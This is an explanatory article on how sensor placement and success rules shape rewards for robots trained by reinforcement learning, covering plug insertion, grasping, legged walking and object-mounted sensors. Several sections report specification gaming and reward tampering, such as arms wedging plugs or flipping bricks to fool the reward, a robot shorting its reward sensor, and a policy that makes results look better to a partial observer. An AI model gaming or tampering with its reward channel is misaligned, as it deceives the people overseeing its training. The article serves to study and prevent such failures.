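# Where to place the sensor that defines success when robots learn by trial and error

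## How a robot's success is measured, and how the measurement fails

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, the result receives a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise the score. Engineers have used it to teach robot arms to fit connectors, assemble computer parts and flip objects in a pan. A simulator can compute the score easily because it already holds the position of every object. To score a real robot, engineers have to install a sensor, write software to interpret its readings, and set a rule for what counts as done. The sensor's position affects what it can detect, and therefore what the robot learns.

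### Trial and error on a robot

In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a Franka arm, a common research robot, to push a plug into a socket. The arm starts each try, or episode, with the plug in its gripper, and the starting position shifts by about a centimetre along each axis from one episode to the next. An episode ends when the plug is fully in, when the attempt has plainly failed, or after 190 control steps.

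At every step a policy, the learned rule that turns the robot's observations into actions, picks the next movement. The observations might combine a camera image with proprioception, the robot's readings of its own body, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe. The reward is the number that the learning algorithm makes the policy increase. More exactly, the algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

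J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards worth a little less. In the plug task, a human operator judges the outcome, and the robot receives a sparse reward of 1 on success and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore γᵀ for a success and 0 for a failure, so maximising it means succeeding as often as possible, with a slight preference for succeeding sooner. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scheme for charger and Ethernet plugs.

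Sparse rewards are easy to define but slow to learn from, because an arm that stops a millimetre short gets the same reward as one that never moved. A dense reward gives partial credit along the way. Nie and colleagues train a network to estimate progress p, between 0 and 1, from video, and add γp_{t+1} − p_t to the reward at each step. With this addition, the arm reached ten successes in a row after 15 minutes, compared with about 45 minutes with the sparse reward alone, but they ran each only once. A larger comparison, over three insertion tasks with three runs per task, also favoured the dense reward, with an average success rate of 60% after half an hour of training, against about 23% for the sparse reward.

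Partial credit can also go wrong, because it rewards something other than the finished job. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, describes a charger task that gave a large reward for lining up the plug but only a single bonus for inserting it. The arm carried the charger to the socket and hovered there. Nie and colleagues' formula guards against this by setting the progress estimate p to zero at the end of an episode. The discounted extra terms then cancel in sequence and sum to −p₀, a number fixed before the robot moves, so hovering brings no extra reward. A poor progress estimate can slow learning, but in principle the operator's verdict still determines which policy is best.

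### From the plug to the reward number

That leaves the verdict itself. The success condition is the physical fact the designer wants, here a plug fully seated in its socket. The measurement channel is the whole path from that fact to the reward:

1. Physical fact: the plug's pins sit at some depth in the socket.
2. Sensor: a camera, a force gauge in the wrist or a live electrical contact turns part of that fact into a reading.
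3. Estimator or classifier: software turns the reading into a quantity that bears on the task, such as the plug's depth in millimetres or the probability that a picture shows a finished insertion.
4. Threshold: a cut-off turns that quantity into yes or no.
5. Reward: yes becomes 1, no becomes 0.
6. Policy update: the algorithm stores the reward alongside the robot's observations and actions, trains a second network to predict future reward from them, and shifts the policy towards actions with high predictions.

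Projects determine success in very different ways. In *BEE* (2026), an operator presses a button once a charger is inserted, which replaces the sensor, the classifier and the threshold. For a cloth-aligning task, the same project uses software that counts an attempt as a success when two outlines in the image overlap by more than 0.85, measured as shared area divided by combined area. *eRLT* (2026) gives its operator a third label, truncation, for episodes that were cut off, so that they are not recorded as failures. Luo and colleagues train a yes-or-no classifier for each task.

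The threshold for success should be chosen as carefully as the sensor. *WireCraft* (2026), a simulated benchmark for plugging in flexible cables, records separately whether the connector came within 2 cm of the socket and whether its tip seated. Policies working from camera images got within 2 cm noticeably more often than they seated the tip. A success signal with a 2 cm threshold would have counted those near misses as successes. Because the algorithm learns repeatedly from stored attempts, a single false positive, meaning a failed attempt scored as a success, can affect many updates.

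The whole channel fits in one line:

reward = f(h(s))

Here s is the full physical state of the scene, h(s) is the sensor's reading of it, and f is the judgement based on that reading, including the threshold. If two states s₁ and s₂ produce the same reading, so that h(s₁) = h(s₂), then f(h(s₁)) = f(h(s₂)) for any f. For example, if a camera looks down on the socket and the gripper hides the last two millimetres of the plug, a plug resting on the rim gives the same picture as one that is fully inserted. No classifier can tell them apart, however large it is and however many labelled images it was trained on, because its input is identical. The designer can only choose between scoring the picture 1, which rewards failures, and scoring it 0, which withholds the reward from real successes.

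The same argument applies to video, since h can stand for a whole recording. Video helps only if some frame differs between success and failure. Changing h also helps, either by moving the camera or by adding a second reading that differs where the first does not.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze training under these conditions when the judge is a person who observes only part of what happens and fills in the rest from belief. The policy that scores best is the one whose attempts look best to that person. They prove that if this policy is worse than the truly best one, it makes its results look better than they are, sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, or does both. They describe one exception, which they call unrealistic. A judge who knew exactly how the policy behaves and how the world responds could give correct scores on average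 without looking at all. For example, an operator who knew that nine in ten plugs that look seated really are could score the ambiguous picture 0.9. But that proportion changes as training changes the policy.

The robot also cannot work out from the reward alone where the reward is wrong, as Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues show in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). For any world with a true reward between 0 and 1 and a faulty reward channel, there is a second world, with the good and bad states swapped and a different fault, that yields exactly the same observed rewards. The robot behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to a constant, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. If the fault could take any form, no learning rule can avoid this, and somebody has to supply outside knowledge about which readings to trust.

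### Four ways the channel fails

The letters f and h also help distinguish four similar-looking failures in which the reward is high but the plug is not in.

**The sensor cannot detect whether the task succeeded.** Here h gives the same reading for success and failure, as when the gripper hides the last two millimetres. This is common. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, labelled 1,117 videos of real robots at work and found that over a third of the single camera views gave partial or insufficient evidence for judging the task. They also tested 27 automated evaluators, and none had a way to report that the decisive view was missing.

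**The judge has learned a shortcut.** Here the reading does distinguish success from failure, but f doesn't use the difference. If the gripper had let go of the plug in every training picture of a success, the classifier may have learned to recognise an open gripper. Elapsed time can be a shortcut too, because it increases with task progress in successful demonstrations. When Liang and colleagues looked at attempts that lost progress or ended incomplete, nearly two thirds of the evaluators tracked elapsed time more closely than task progress on most of them.

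**Training exploits the judge's errors.** The channel still works as it did when installed, but training pushes the policy towards states where f(h(s)) is wrongly high. An arm might learn to wedge the plug at the one angle that the classifier mistakes for seated. Everitt and colleagues cite a boat-racing program that circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and lost every race. Examples in robotics include a simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object and a learned reward that increased wrong-object failures as the policy trained on it. A blind spot or a shortcut exists before training and may do little harm while the policy rarely goes near it, but exploitation begins when training leads the policy there.

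**The robot tampers with the channel.** Here the robot's actions change h or f. For example, the arm knocks the camera so that it points at a neighbouring socket with a plug already in it. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that stands in the shower, short-circuits its reward sensor and receives the maximum reward from then on. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, adds a third kind from the same line of work, which is influencing the people whose feedback trains a reward model. Of these, an arm bolted down beside a camera can reach only the inputs. Tampering doesn't require intention, because the algorithm reinforces any action that raises the reward, including an accidental bump.

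Exploitation and tampering can be hard to tell apart. Covering the lens with the arm is tampering, because the camera can no longer capture any information about the plug. A pose that only looks right from the camera's angle is exploitation, because the camera is still working normally. The distinction matters because the two problems need different fixes. More training images do not help a sensor that cannot detect whether the task succeeded, and even a perfect classifier does not stop the arm from knocking over the camera.

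### What the score is for

How much an error matters depends on how the score is used. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for checking robot behaviour, distinguishes four uses.

| Use of the score | Where the attempts come from | What a wrong score can do |
|---|---|---|
| Curating data: choosing which recorded attempts to train on | A fixed collection, recorded without reference to the score | A failure goes into the training data as a good example |
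| Ranking policies: choosing which one to deploy | Ordinary trials of each policy | The worse policy ships |
| Training reward | A policy that keeps changing so as to raise the score | The policy satisfies the channel without doing the task |
| Runtime gate: letting an action go ahead or stopping it | Live operation, with milliseconds to decide | Damaged hardware |

Random errors matter little in curation and ranking. If the channel passes a failed attempt with probability a and rejects a successful one with probability b, a policy with a true success rate of p will have a measured rate of a + (1 − a − b)p. With a and b both at 10%, true rates of 60% and 80% are measured as 58% and 74%. The measured rates are wrong but in the right order, and more trials reduce the remaining effect of chance. This assumes that a and b are the same for both policies. If one policy tends to fail in ways that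 look like success, the order can flip.

Errors that were random and independent at each attempt would not ruin training either, because the expected reward would follow the same line and still rise with p. Most reinforcement learning methods allow for such noise, as Everitt and colleagues point out in their 2017 paper; a reward that is wrong in a consistent direction in particular states is a harder problem. A trained classifier makes this kind of error, since it normally gives the same picture the same score every time. Such errors only look random in a fixed set of recordings, because nothing steered the attempts towards them.

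Training steers a policy toward the mistakes of the channel that reports success. Suppose that wedged plugs make up 1% of early attempts, and that the channel counts them as successes but is right about everything else. It is 99% accurate, which most builders would accept. A policy that learns to wedge the plug every time then receives the full reward without ever completing the task, and the channel's accuracy on that policy's attempts falls to zero. A runtime gate has a similar problem when the controller proposes another action after each refusal, because the controller keeps proposing actions until the gate approves one, which may be an action it should have refused.

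Liang and colleagues also conclude from their tests that a score needs more fidelity as optimisation pressure grows, meaning as a process searches harder for behaviour that scores high. They found that the tenth of attempts ranked highest by one model, RoboReward, contained about twice the share of completed tasks that a random pick would, which is useful for curation. But the smaller model's score dropped only about 4% of the times the task slid backwards, and a reward meant to guide each movement needs to register those setbacks. An accuracy figure measured for one use is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in another. Wan and colleagues report that every agreement rate they collected came from attempts that nobody had optimised against the checker.

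### Availability against credibility

Wan and colleagues compare checkers on two properties, availability and credibility. Availability covers how many resources a verdict takes, how early in the attempt it arrives and how often one can ask for it. Credibility is how much we can infer about the task from a high score. Across their survey, credibility falls as availability rises.

An operator who looks at the plug usually gives the most credible judgment of success, but this takes a person's time at every episode. A written rule, such as "depth greater than 15 mm", is easy to apply but only as good as the depth estimate behind it. An image classifier can score every frame, though its reliability depends on how closely the scene resembles its training pictures. The policy's own confidence requires the least extra computation because the robot already calculates it. However, it reflects the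 policy more than the plug's actual position, so a failure can still score well if it resembles situations the policy was trained on.

This is a pattern across the literature, and Wan and colleagues do not put the two properties on a common numerical scale. People also make mistakes, and studies seldom report the error rate of the human labels they rely on. Some channels seem to avoid the trade-off. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019) rewarded an arm whenever the USB connection it was making went live. This reward was automatic, immediate and very close to what they wanted to measure, but they could detect the connection automatically for only one of their three connectors.

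## Reading success from the robot's own body

A robot already carries sensors that its controller reads many times a second. Using them to judge success adds almost no cost or delay, and nothing can block them the way a stray hand can block a camera. But they measure the robot, and most success conditions are about something else, such as an object or the ground.

### What the sensors measure

A joint encoder measures the angle of one joint. Software can use the angles of all the joints and the lengths of the arm's segments to calculate where the hand is relative to the robot's base, a method called forward kinematics. This doesn't show whether the hand has reached a cup, because the calculation doesn't include the cup's position. Other body sensors have similar limits.

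| Sensor | What it measures | What it can only suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Joint encoders | Joint angles, and so the position of a hand or foot relative to the body | The hand has reached the object |
| Gripper position | The gap between the fingers | An object fills the gap |
| Motor current | Roughly, the torque at a joint | The arm is pushing against something |
| Force-torque sensor in the wrist | Three forces and three torques between arm and hand | The part has seated, or has jammed |
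| Tactile sensor on a fingertip | Pressure, sideways force and the shape of the contact | The grip will hold |
| Inertial measurement unit (IMU) | The body's acceleration and rate of rotation | The robot's speed and distance travelled |

Even the signals in the middle column can need some processing. Motor current rises when an arm pushes on something, but also when it lifts its own weight or overcomes friction. *FILIC* (2025) compared policies that received raw joint torques with policies that received an estimate of the force at the hand. On four real tasks, the force estimate raised success rates by 10 to 23 percentage points over raw torque. *FILIC* used these readings as policy inputs rather than rewards, but a reward built on raw torque would also mix contact force with the effects of the arm's weight and friction.

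### Grasping: the gap between the fingers

Grasping is the task where a body reading comes closest to answering the question. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, ran between 6 and 14 arms for two months and collected about 800,000 grasp attempts without anyone labelling the results. Each attempt ended with a command to close the gripper, and software then applied a simple rule:

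success if the gripper's position reading is greater than 1 cm

If a robot's fingers stop more than a centimetre apart when they close, they have probably gripped something. Grasps labelled this way were used to train a network to predict, from a camera image and a proposed movement, whether a grasp would succeed.

The rule often failed to detect thin objects in the gripper, because they leave it almost closed. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them, but a small error in the reading could then make an empty gripper look full. The fingers also wore down unevenly over the months, so the same reading may not mean the same gap on every arm.

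Levine and colleagues therefore added a drop test. The arm lifted out of the camera's view, and the camera photographed the bin before and after the gripper opened. If the two pictures differed, something had fallen into the bin; otherwise, the gripper had been empty. The test needs a camera, but the software doesn't have to recognise any object. It works on thin objects such as a sheet of paper, which barely parts the fingers but still changes the picture when it lands.

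Two years later, *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) detected grasps by the picture comparison alone. Its seven arms made 580,000 attempts. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if subtracting one picture from the other left a difference above a threshold, and each step before the end carried a penalty of 0.05 to encourage quick grasps. In the version where the policy decided when to stop, the gripper also had to be above a set height at that moment.

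The QT-Opt paper does not explain why it left out the 1 cm rule, but the rule would have been a risky reward. In the 2016 experiment, the gripper always closed at the end. The QT-Opt policy chose when to open and close the gripper, so it could have earned the reward under the 1 cm rule by finishing with the gripper open and empty.

Gripper readings were still useful as input to the policy. In tests on the stored attempts, a policy given only the camera image succeeded 53% of the time. Adding whether the gripper was open or closed raised this to 58%, and adding its height raised it to 70%.

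The final policy grasped unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. Kalashnikov and colleagues checked 28 attempts that the picture test had marked as failures and found that three were successful grasps. They note that the test can miss small objects. They do not report checking the attempts marked as successes, so the rate of false positives is unknown.

When the measurement is taken also matters. The robot often lifted a soft toy octopus by one tentacle, classified the grasp as successful from the image, and ended the attempt. The toy then slipped out as the arm kept rising, and the drop test correctly recorded a failure. A finger reading taken at the start of the lift could have recorded a success.

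Neither test identifies the object, which was fine here because any object in the bin would do. If the instruction had been to pick up the stapler, both tests would have passed a robot that picked up the tape dispenser. This is a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the right action on an object the instruction did not name.

### Walking: a speed that no sensor measures

For a legged robot, success usually means moving over the ground at a chosen speed, and the robot has to infer that speed. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained a four-legged Unitree A1 to walk in about 20 minutes on surfaces including grass, bark mulch and a hiking trail. Indoors they first measured its speed with a virtual-reality tracking system. This was not practical outdoors, so they switched to an estimate from the robot's own sensors. The reward was:

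r = r_v − 0.1ω²

Here ω is the robot's turning rate, and r_v depends on its forward speed. r_v is 1 when that speed is between the target and twice the target. Below the target it falls linearly, to 0.5 when the robot stands still and 0 when it walks backwards at the target speed.

The speed estimate comes from an earlier system, which *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (Smith, Kew and colleagues, 2021) describes. Software adds up the accelerometer's readings to get a speed, then corrects it using the legs. When a contact sensor shows that a foot is on the ground, the software treats the foot as stationary, so the body must be moving at the foot's speed relative to the body, but in the opposite direction. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, merges the two estimates. Compared with motion capture, the estimated speed was acceptable, but the estimated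 position drifted over several episodes.

The assumption about the foot is where slipping gets in. For the leg-based part of the estimate:

estimated body speed = true body speed − true foot speed over the ground

If the robot's feet slip backwards at 0.3 m/s while its body stays in place, the leg measurements show it moving forwards at 0.3 m/s. If that is the target speed, r_v rises from 0.5 to 1 even though the robot hasn't moved. The accelerometer readings would conflict with the leg measurements at first, but the filter depends on the legs to correct the accelerometer's slow drift, so the error from steady slipping is hard to remove.

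Drift is the other way in. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, reward a humanoid using the IMU alone, partly for following a commanded acceleration and partly for holding a speed that the software gets by summing accelerations:

v̂_t = v̂_{t−1} + a_tΔt

Here v̂ is the estimated speed, a the measured acceleration and Δt the time between readings. In simulation, where the readings had no noise or bias, two humanoid models learned to walk within 14 minutes of experience and reached 0.48 m/s when commanded to walk at 0.5 m/s. Bohlinger and Peters expect sensor errors to accumulate in the reward on a real robot. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² would add 0.6 m/s to the estimated speed over one of their 12-second episodes, more than the commanded speed.

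Measurements on real robots show both problems. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) found that speed estimates from summed accelerations alone drifted from the true speed within seconds. Adding measurements from the legs prevented most of the drift but made the estimates too low. The robot had no foot contact sensors, so the software assumed that all four feet were always on the ground, and legs swinging forwards pulled the average down. Smith and colleagues (2022) also found a consistent underestimate when they compared their estimates with the tracking system. Underestimating speed is fairly harmless, because the robot has to walk faster to earn the same reward. Both robots learned to walk, and the one in *Gait in Eight* reached 0.85 m/s indoors after about eight minutes of training data.

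### Has a robot exploited its own speed estimate?

The one clear case comes from early experiments in which Smith and colleagues rewarded forward speed in the robot's own frame of reference, where "forward" means wherever the nose points. The A1 learned to dive onto its head, because a robot falling nose first is moving quickly in that direction. The problem was the quantity they had chosen to reward, not slipping, drift or a sensor error, and they fixed it by counting only the part of the speed that runs parallel to the ground.

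None of these hardware studies reports a robot that learned to slip its feet or exploit drift for reward. The closest case is in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), where a four-legged robot rewarded mainly for forward speed learned to slide forwards on a slippery surface. It kept its posture and did move forwards, so sliding looks like a reasonable way to cross a slippery floor.

The absence of reported exploits is weak evidence of safety. These robots trained for only minutes, so they had little opportunity to find and exploit errors in the estimate, and the errors that the two teams measured would not have increased the reward. Smith and colleagues also ended an episode whenever the body tilted more than 30 degrees. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of exploits by AI systems, points out that a similar reset in a simulated walking task rules out other workable solutions as well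 as falls.

There is better evidence that policies follow an estimator's errors when they receive the estimate as an input. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), accelerometer error made a robot drift sideways when it was commanded to step in place. Adding an offset to the estimated sideways speed made the robot move the opposite way at the same speed, which brought the estimate to zero. If the reward had been computed from the same estimate, the robot would have received full reward for stepping in place while it drifted.

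A dancing humanoid in *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) had the same problem with its estimated position. Retraining it in simulation with drifting position readings taught it to rely on them less. Its simulated reward fell from 40.3 to 35.4, but on hardware it stayed up for 22 seconds on a hard floor without a rope. The earlier version, which scored higher in simulation, had needed a foam mat and a steadying hand.

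*Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022) offers a more hopeful hypothesis, that a policy trained together with an estimator learns to avoid states where the estimate is unreliable. This makes sense if the reward is based on the robot's true speed, which a simulator can supply. If the reward is based on the estimate itself, it does not discourage the policy from entering states where the estimate is too high.

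A more accurate estimator leaves a policy less error to exploit. In *TRACE*, Kong, Kim and Hwangbo (2026) trained a network to estimate motion from the IMU and leg readings while giving less weight to feet that move against the ground. Soft ground and the rolling of a rounded foot also break the stationary-foot assumption, and on an air mattress their estimator cut position error by about 54%. However, they tested it on recorded walks, not with a policy that was training to push the estimate upwards.

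### Touch and force as reward

Touch sensors get closer to the object, and several recent projects use them for partial credit. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TaRL*, trained a network to estimate task progress from how soft pads on the two fingertips deform. They trained it to raise its estimate steadily from 0 to 1 on successful recordings and to output 0 on failed ones. They also played successful recordings partly in reverse, so that the estimate would fall when the robot lost progress.

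In simulation, adding the tactile reward raised success at threading a nut from 34% to 56%. On a real arm, it raised success at picking up a cube from 37% to 97% and at inserting a peg by 10 percentage points. A comparable reward learned from camera images rose quickly as the gripper approached a gear but levelled off on contact, while the tactile reward was still increasing. The tactile reward was also less affected by moving the object, since a firm grip produces much the same reading anywhere on the table.

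Wu and colleagues wrote a simpler rule that rewarded the robot whenever its touch sensors detected a grasp. Policies learned nut threading more slowly with this rule than with the learned reward. Once the robot was holding the nut, the rule gave the same reward for good and bad movements.

One caveat to the real-arm results is that the policies learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts, which a person had labelled as successes or failures. Because the policies never acted during training, they could not discover new ways of pressing on the robot's fingertips that score well. The network also receives readings scaled to the largest value in each recording. This helps it handle new objects but removes the absolute force, so the network would be a poor guide to whether the robot was squeezing too hard.

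Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTacTune*, did train on a live robot, with two tactile terms in the reward:

grasp bonus = 1 if the average depth of the dent in the fingertip pad exceeds a threshold, otherwise 0

safety penalty = 1 if the average sideways shift of markers in the pad exceeds a threshold, otherwise 0

The bonus adds to the reward, while triggering the penalty subtracts a large amount from it and resets the robot. Other terms reward the robot for reaching the object and moving it along a planned path, and an operator awards the final 1 for success. On four tasks, including inserting a charger and opening a box, success rates rose from 5–40% to 85–100% after 40 to 80 minutes of practice. The policy also received touch readings as input, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the tactile reward.

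Both terms reduce touch to yes or no. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025), which compares rewards for pushing an object with and without force and touch terms, does the same, using a threshold to make contact detection more reliable. A single threshold discards the continuous changes in force and torque that fingertip recordings in *TORL-VLA* (2026) show as a robot closes a latch or inserts a cup.

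### When a body reading is enough

The robot's movements change all of these readings, whether or not the object moves. Fingers that close on the rim of the bin stay more than a centimetre apart, and a fingertip pressed against the table dents as it would against a cube. During training, a policy can find and exploit such states just by moving the robot.

Body readings are much more credible when the success condition is about the body. Smith and colleagues' 2021 robot learned by imitating recorded movements, and three quarters of the reward's weight went to matching joint angles, joint speeds and foot positions, which encoders measure well. The remaining quarter involved the motion of the body as a whole. Yu and colleagues' safety penalty has a similar advantage, because excessive force at the fingertip is what they want to prevent.

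The manipulation projects that trained real arms used body readings to supplement other evidence about an object. Wu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues gave partial credit based on touch, but had a person make the final judgment of success. Kalashnikov and colleagues used the gripper's height as an extra condition for success, but relied on the two pictures of the bin to tell whether the robot had picked something up.

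## Putting sensors on the object or in the room

When success depends on an object, an engineer can measure the object directly. The engineer can surround the workspace with tracking cameras, stick printed markers on the object, build a sensor into it, stand it on a scale or wire it into a circuit. These readings are usually more credible than those from the robot's own body. But someone has to install and calibrate the instrument for each object, and it may still measure only part of the success condition.

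| Instrument | What it measures | Rough precision | Set-up | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | Positions of markers in the room | Well under a millimetre | Many calibrated cameras, markers on every object | Loses markers that a hand or object covers |
| Printed markers | Position and orientation of a coded pattern | Millimetres and a few degrees | A printer and one or more ordinary cameras | Covered markers, blur, steep viewing angles |
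| Motion sensor on a door | Angle of the door or handle | About a degree | One sensor per door | Drift, loose mounting |
| Angle sensors inside a puzzle cube | Rotation of each face | About 6° | Rebuilding the object | Wear, errors that add up |
| Scale | Downward force | About a gram for a kitchen scale | One scale under the container | Counts anything that presses on it |
| Electrical contact | Whether a circuit is live | Yes or no | Wiring and a detector | Works only for parts that carry a signal |

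### Tracking an object from outside

A motion-capture system films small markers from several directions and calculates each marker's position by triangulation. Several markers on a rigid object also give its orientation. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes Dactyl, an OpenAI system that turns a block to requested orientations in a five-fingered robot hand, using 16 tracking cameras. The tracker is rated accurate to about 20 micrometres but did worse in use because the fingers and block hid some markers, others sat slightly out of place, and readings arrived late. To prepare the policy for this, the team trained it in a simulator that froze a marker's position whenever the marker came close to the block or to another marker.

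Printed markers are much cheaper. In *MoDex* (2024), a robot hand turned an object carrying AprilTags, which are printed square patterns that software can recognise. Using a single camera, the software recorded the object's position in the image and its rotation about one axis. That was enough for the task, but a reward based on these readings could miss an object that had tipped over. Covering more angles takes more cameras and markers. *DexterCap* (2026), a relatively low-cost system for recording human hands as they handle objects, uses a ring of synchronised industrial cameras and coded patches on the fingers and the object.

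### Sensors inside the object

Early work on door opening put the sensor on the door. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (2016), two robot arms learned to hook a handle and pull a door open, with a motion sensor attached to the back of the door. The reward had three parts:

r = −c₁ · (distance from hand to handle) + c₂ · (d₀ − d) − c₃ · (size of the movement command)

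Here d is the difference between the sensor's current orientation and its orientation when the door is open, d₀ is the same difference when the door is closed, and the c's are fixed weights. The first part needs only the arm's joint readings and the known position of the handle. For a while the arms held the hook near the handle without pulling, which satisfies the first part, and only the door sensor could detect that the door had not opened. After about two and a half hours, the arms opened the door in 20 out of 20 trials.

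The policy also received the sensor's reading as an input, so the trained robot would need a sensor on every door it opened. *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (Sermanet, Xu and Levine, 2016) removed the sensor from both the input and the reward, and used a score learned from 11 videos of doors being opened as the reward instead. A robot arm learned about as quickly with this score as with the door sensor. Both versions started from a demonstration that already worked about 10% of the time, so the comparison doesn't show how well a robot would learn from either reward if it started with no ability to open a door.

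Sermanet and colleagues considered sensors for pouring but rejected them because they would be complicated and would change how the scene looked. A scale under the glass might be the simplest option, but it measures all the force on it, not just the weight of the water in the glass. Water spilled onto the scale adds to the reading, and a gripper pressing down with 2 newtons gives about the same reading as 200 grams of water. A policy trained only on this reading could learn to press down instead of pouring.

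OpenAI's researchers made the most extensive changes to an object. For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), they bought a puzzle cube that transmits its moves by Bluetooth but registers only quarter turns. They kept the outer pieces, redesigned everything inside, and fitted sensors with a resolution of about 5°. In tests on two of these cubes, the average error was 5.9°. The sensors track turns from a known starting position, so the team reset the readings before every trial to stop errors from building up. An operator also turned each face through a full circle from time to time to check for wear.

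The sensors measured only how far each face had turned, so cameras tracked where the cube was in the hand. The researchers then replaced the cube's sensors with a vision network that also estimated the face angles, and ran the same policy ten times with each setup. With the sensors, it completed an average of 26.8 face turns and cube flips per trial, and 20% of trials reached the number needed to solve a fully scrambled cube. With vision alone, the average was 12.8 and no trial reached that number. The better of their vision networks had an average error of about 14° on the top face, but that error was measured against the cube's sensors, which had errors of their own.

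### The live connection as a reward

Electrical contact is the instrument that comes closest to measuring success directly. Schoettler and colleagues used it to train an arm to insert a USB plug, a task in which an error of 1 mm can cause consistent failure, and compared it with two other rewards:

live connection: r = 1 if the USB connection is detected, otherwise 0

distance and force: r = −100‖x − x*‖₁ − 0.002/(‖x − x*‖₂ + ε) − 0.1f

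goal image: r = −(pixel difference between the current image and a picture of the finished job)

In the second formula, x is the gripper's position, x* is the known target position, f is the vertical force and ε is a small constant. Once the distance indicates that the plug is in, the force term changes sign, so the arm earns reward for pressing down. As printed, the middle term lowers the reward close to the target, which is probably a misprint.

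Schoettler and colleagues call the live connection the "exact true reward" for connecting a cable. They tried the rewards with three ways of learning: from scratch, with human demonstrations, and by adding learned corrections to a simple hand-written controller that moves the plug towards the target. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for SAC and the second for TD3, both standard learning algorithms.

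| Reward | From scratch | With demonstrations | With controller | With controller, target shifted by 1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live connection | 16%, 44% | 100% | 88%, 100% | 84%, 36% |
| Distance and force | 28% | Not reported | 100% | 84% |
| Goal image | 36%, 28% | 88% | 100%, 0% | 80%, 0% |

The controller alone succeeded 100% of the time when the target position was exact and 60% when it was 1 mm off.

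With the better algorithm for each reward, the live connection did at least as well as the other rewards in every column. None of the three worked well from scratch, though. The live connection is a sparse reward, so an arm that seldom seats the plug has little to learn from. The paper's text says that every method reached very high success rates with this reward, but its own success rates for learning from scratch don't support that. The live connection worked well with demonstrations or a controller to get the plug near the socket. The choice of algorithm mattered as much as the choice of reward. With the controller, TD3 fell from 100% to 0% success when the goal image replaced the live connection, while SAC did well with both.

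The rewards differ more clearly in what a policy can exploit. When the arm learned from scratch with the goal image, it sometimes moved the plug down in front of or behind the socket. This looked more like the finished job from the camera's angle, so the reward went up. Neither movement would have made the connection live. Adding the hand-written controller prevented this by keeping the plug over the socket, but the controller needs the socket's position, so even the successful runs with image rewards and a controller depended on someone measuring that position beforehand.

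The electrical signal can indicate success slightly too early, because a plug's contacts can meet before the plug is fully seated. It also does not detect damage. Schoettler and colleagues had to replace the USB connector periodically because wear made it easier to insert, which would have made a later policy look better than an earlier one. For two connectors, they could not detect the connection automatically, so they used the other two rewards, one based on a goal image and the other on distance and force. With SAC and the controller, both rewards led to 100% success on both connectors.

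### An exact reading with the wrong rule

More accurate sensors don't improve the rule that turns their readings into a reward. The best-known example comes from a simulator, where the readings were exact. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Rewarding only stacking taught the arm nothing, because it never stacked the bricks by chance, so they added partial credit. In their final scheme, the arm received 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 cm above the table and 1 for stacking it.

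While the researchers were designing these rewards, the arm learned to flip the brick over because the software measured the brick's height at the wrong reference point. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies that point as the brick's underside. Turning the brick upside down raises its underside, so the arm collected the reward for a grasp without picking the brick up. The article suggests that the reward grew with height, but Krakovna corrected this in a reply to readers, explaining that the arm received a fixed amount once the underside was more than 3 cm up. This is why the arm didn't go on to balance the upside-down brick on top of the other one, which would have been harder and earned no more.

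In the notation f(h(s)), the reading h was complete. The simulator held the position and orientation of both bricks, and the policy received them as inputs. The fault was in f, which used one height and ignored the orientation. Motion capture accurate to 20 micrometres would have produced the same result on a real table. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick.

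Popov and colleagues ran into two other problems of this kind. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it kept holding the brick instead of stacking it, because letting go would have ended the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began. After they fixed the rewards, their trained policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

### Training on the simulator's true state

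Popov and colleagues point out that finding the bricks' positions on a real table would take extra instruments, whereas a simulator already has those positions. Researchers call such information privileged state, meaning that the training software has it but the deployed robot will not. Since a robot needs a reward only while it is learning, it can learn from privileged state in simulation and then work from ordinary cameras. Researchers also use the true state as a control in experiments on learned rewards.

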